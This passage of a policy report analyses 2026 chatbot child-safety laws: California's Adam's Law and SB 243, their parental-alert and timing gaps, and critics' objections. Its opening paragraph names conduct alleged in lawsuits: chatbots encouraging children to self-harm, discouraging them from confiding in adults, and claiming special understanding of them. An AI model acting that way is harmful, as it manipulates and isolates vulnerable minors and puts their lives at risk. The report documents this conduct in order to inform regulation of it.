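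Adam's Law more directly addresses the conduct alleged in the lawsuits. It requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to self-harm, discouraging the child from confiding in an appropriate adult, or claiming a special understanding of the child. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, and public prosecutors can seek up to $15,000 per affected child if the violation was intentional.

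Its rule on alerts is weaker than the name suggests. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version required companies to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of signs of a substantial risk. The final text lets them offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line instead. They must tell a parent, if practicable, once they know that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reported that OpenAI publicly supported the bill.

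The timing of Adam's Law may also leave minors with fewer protections for six months. The law deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. The deletion has no delayed start date, so it appears to take effect on 1 January 2027, but the main replacement duties start six months later. The duty to refer suicidal users to help remains in force throughout.

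Critics object to these laws for different reasons. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that SB 243 was worded too broadly and would invite free speech lawsuits, according to ArcaMax. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) objects to age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans, and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. A duty to withhold dangerous details and refer people to help fits that preference fairly well. Age checks are harder to defend because they raise privacy concerns, but Adam's Law lets a company avoid them by giving every user the protections meant for children.

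NPR reports the opposite complaint, that technology companies helped draft many of the state bills, and that some of those enacted in 2026 exempt most popular chatbots. In June, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill on chatbots that discuss mental health with minors and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) reports that later that month, Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed national rules in the SAFE KIDS Act.
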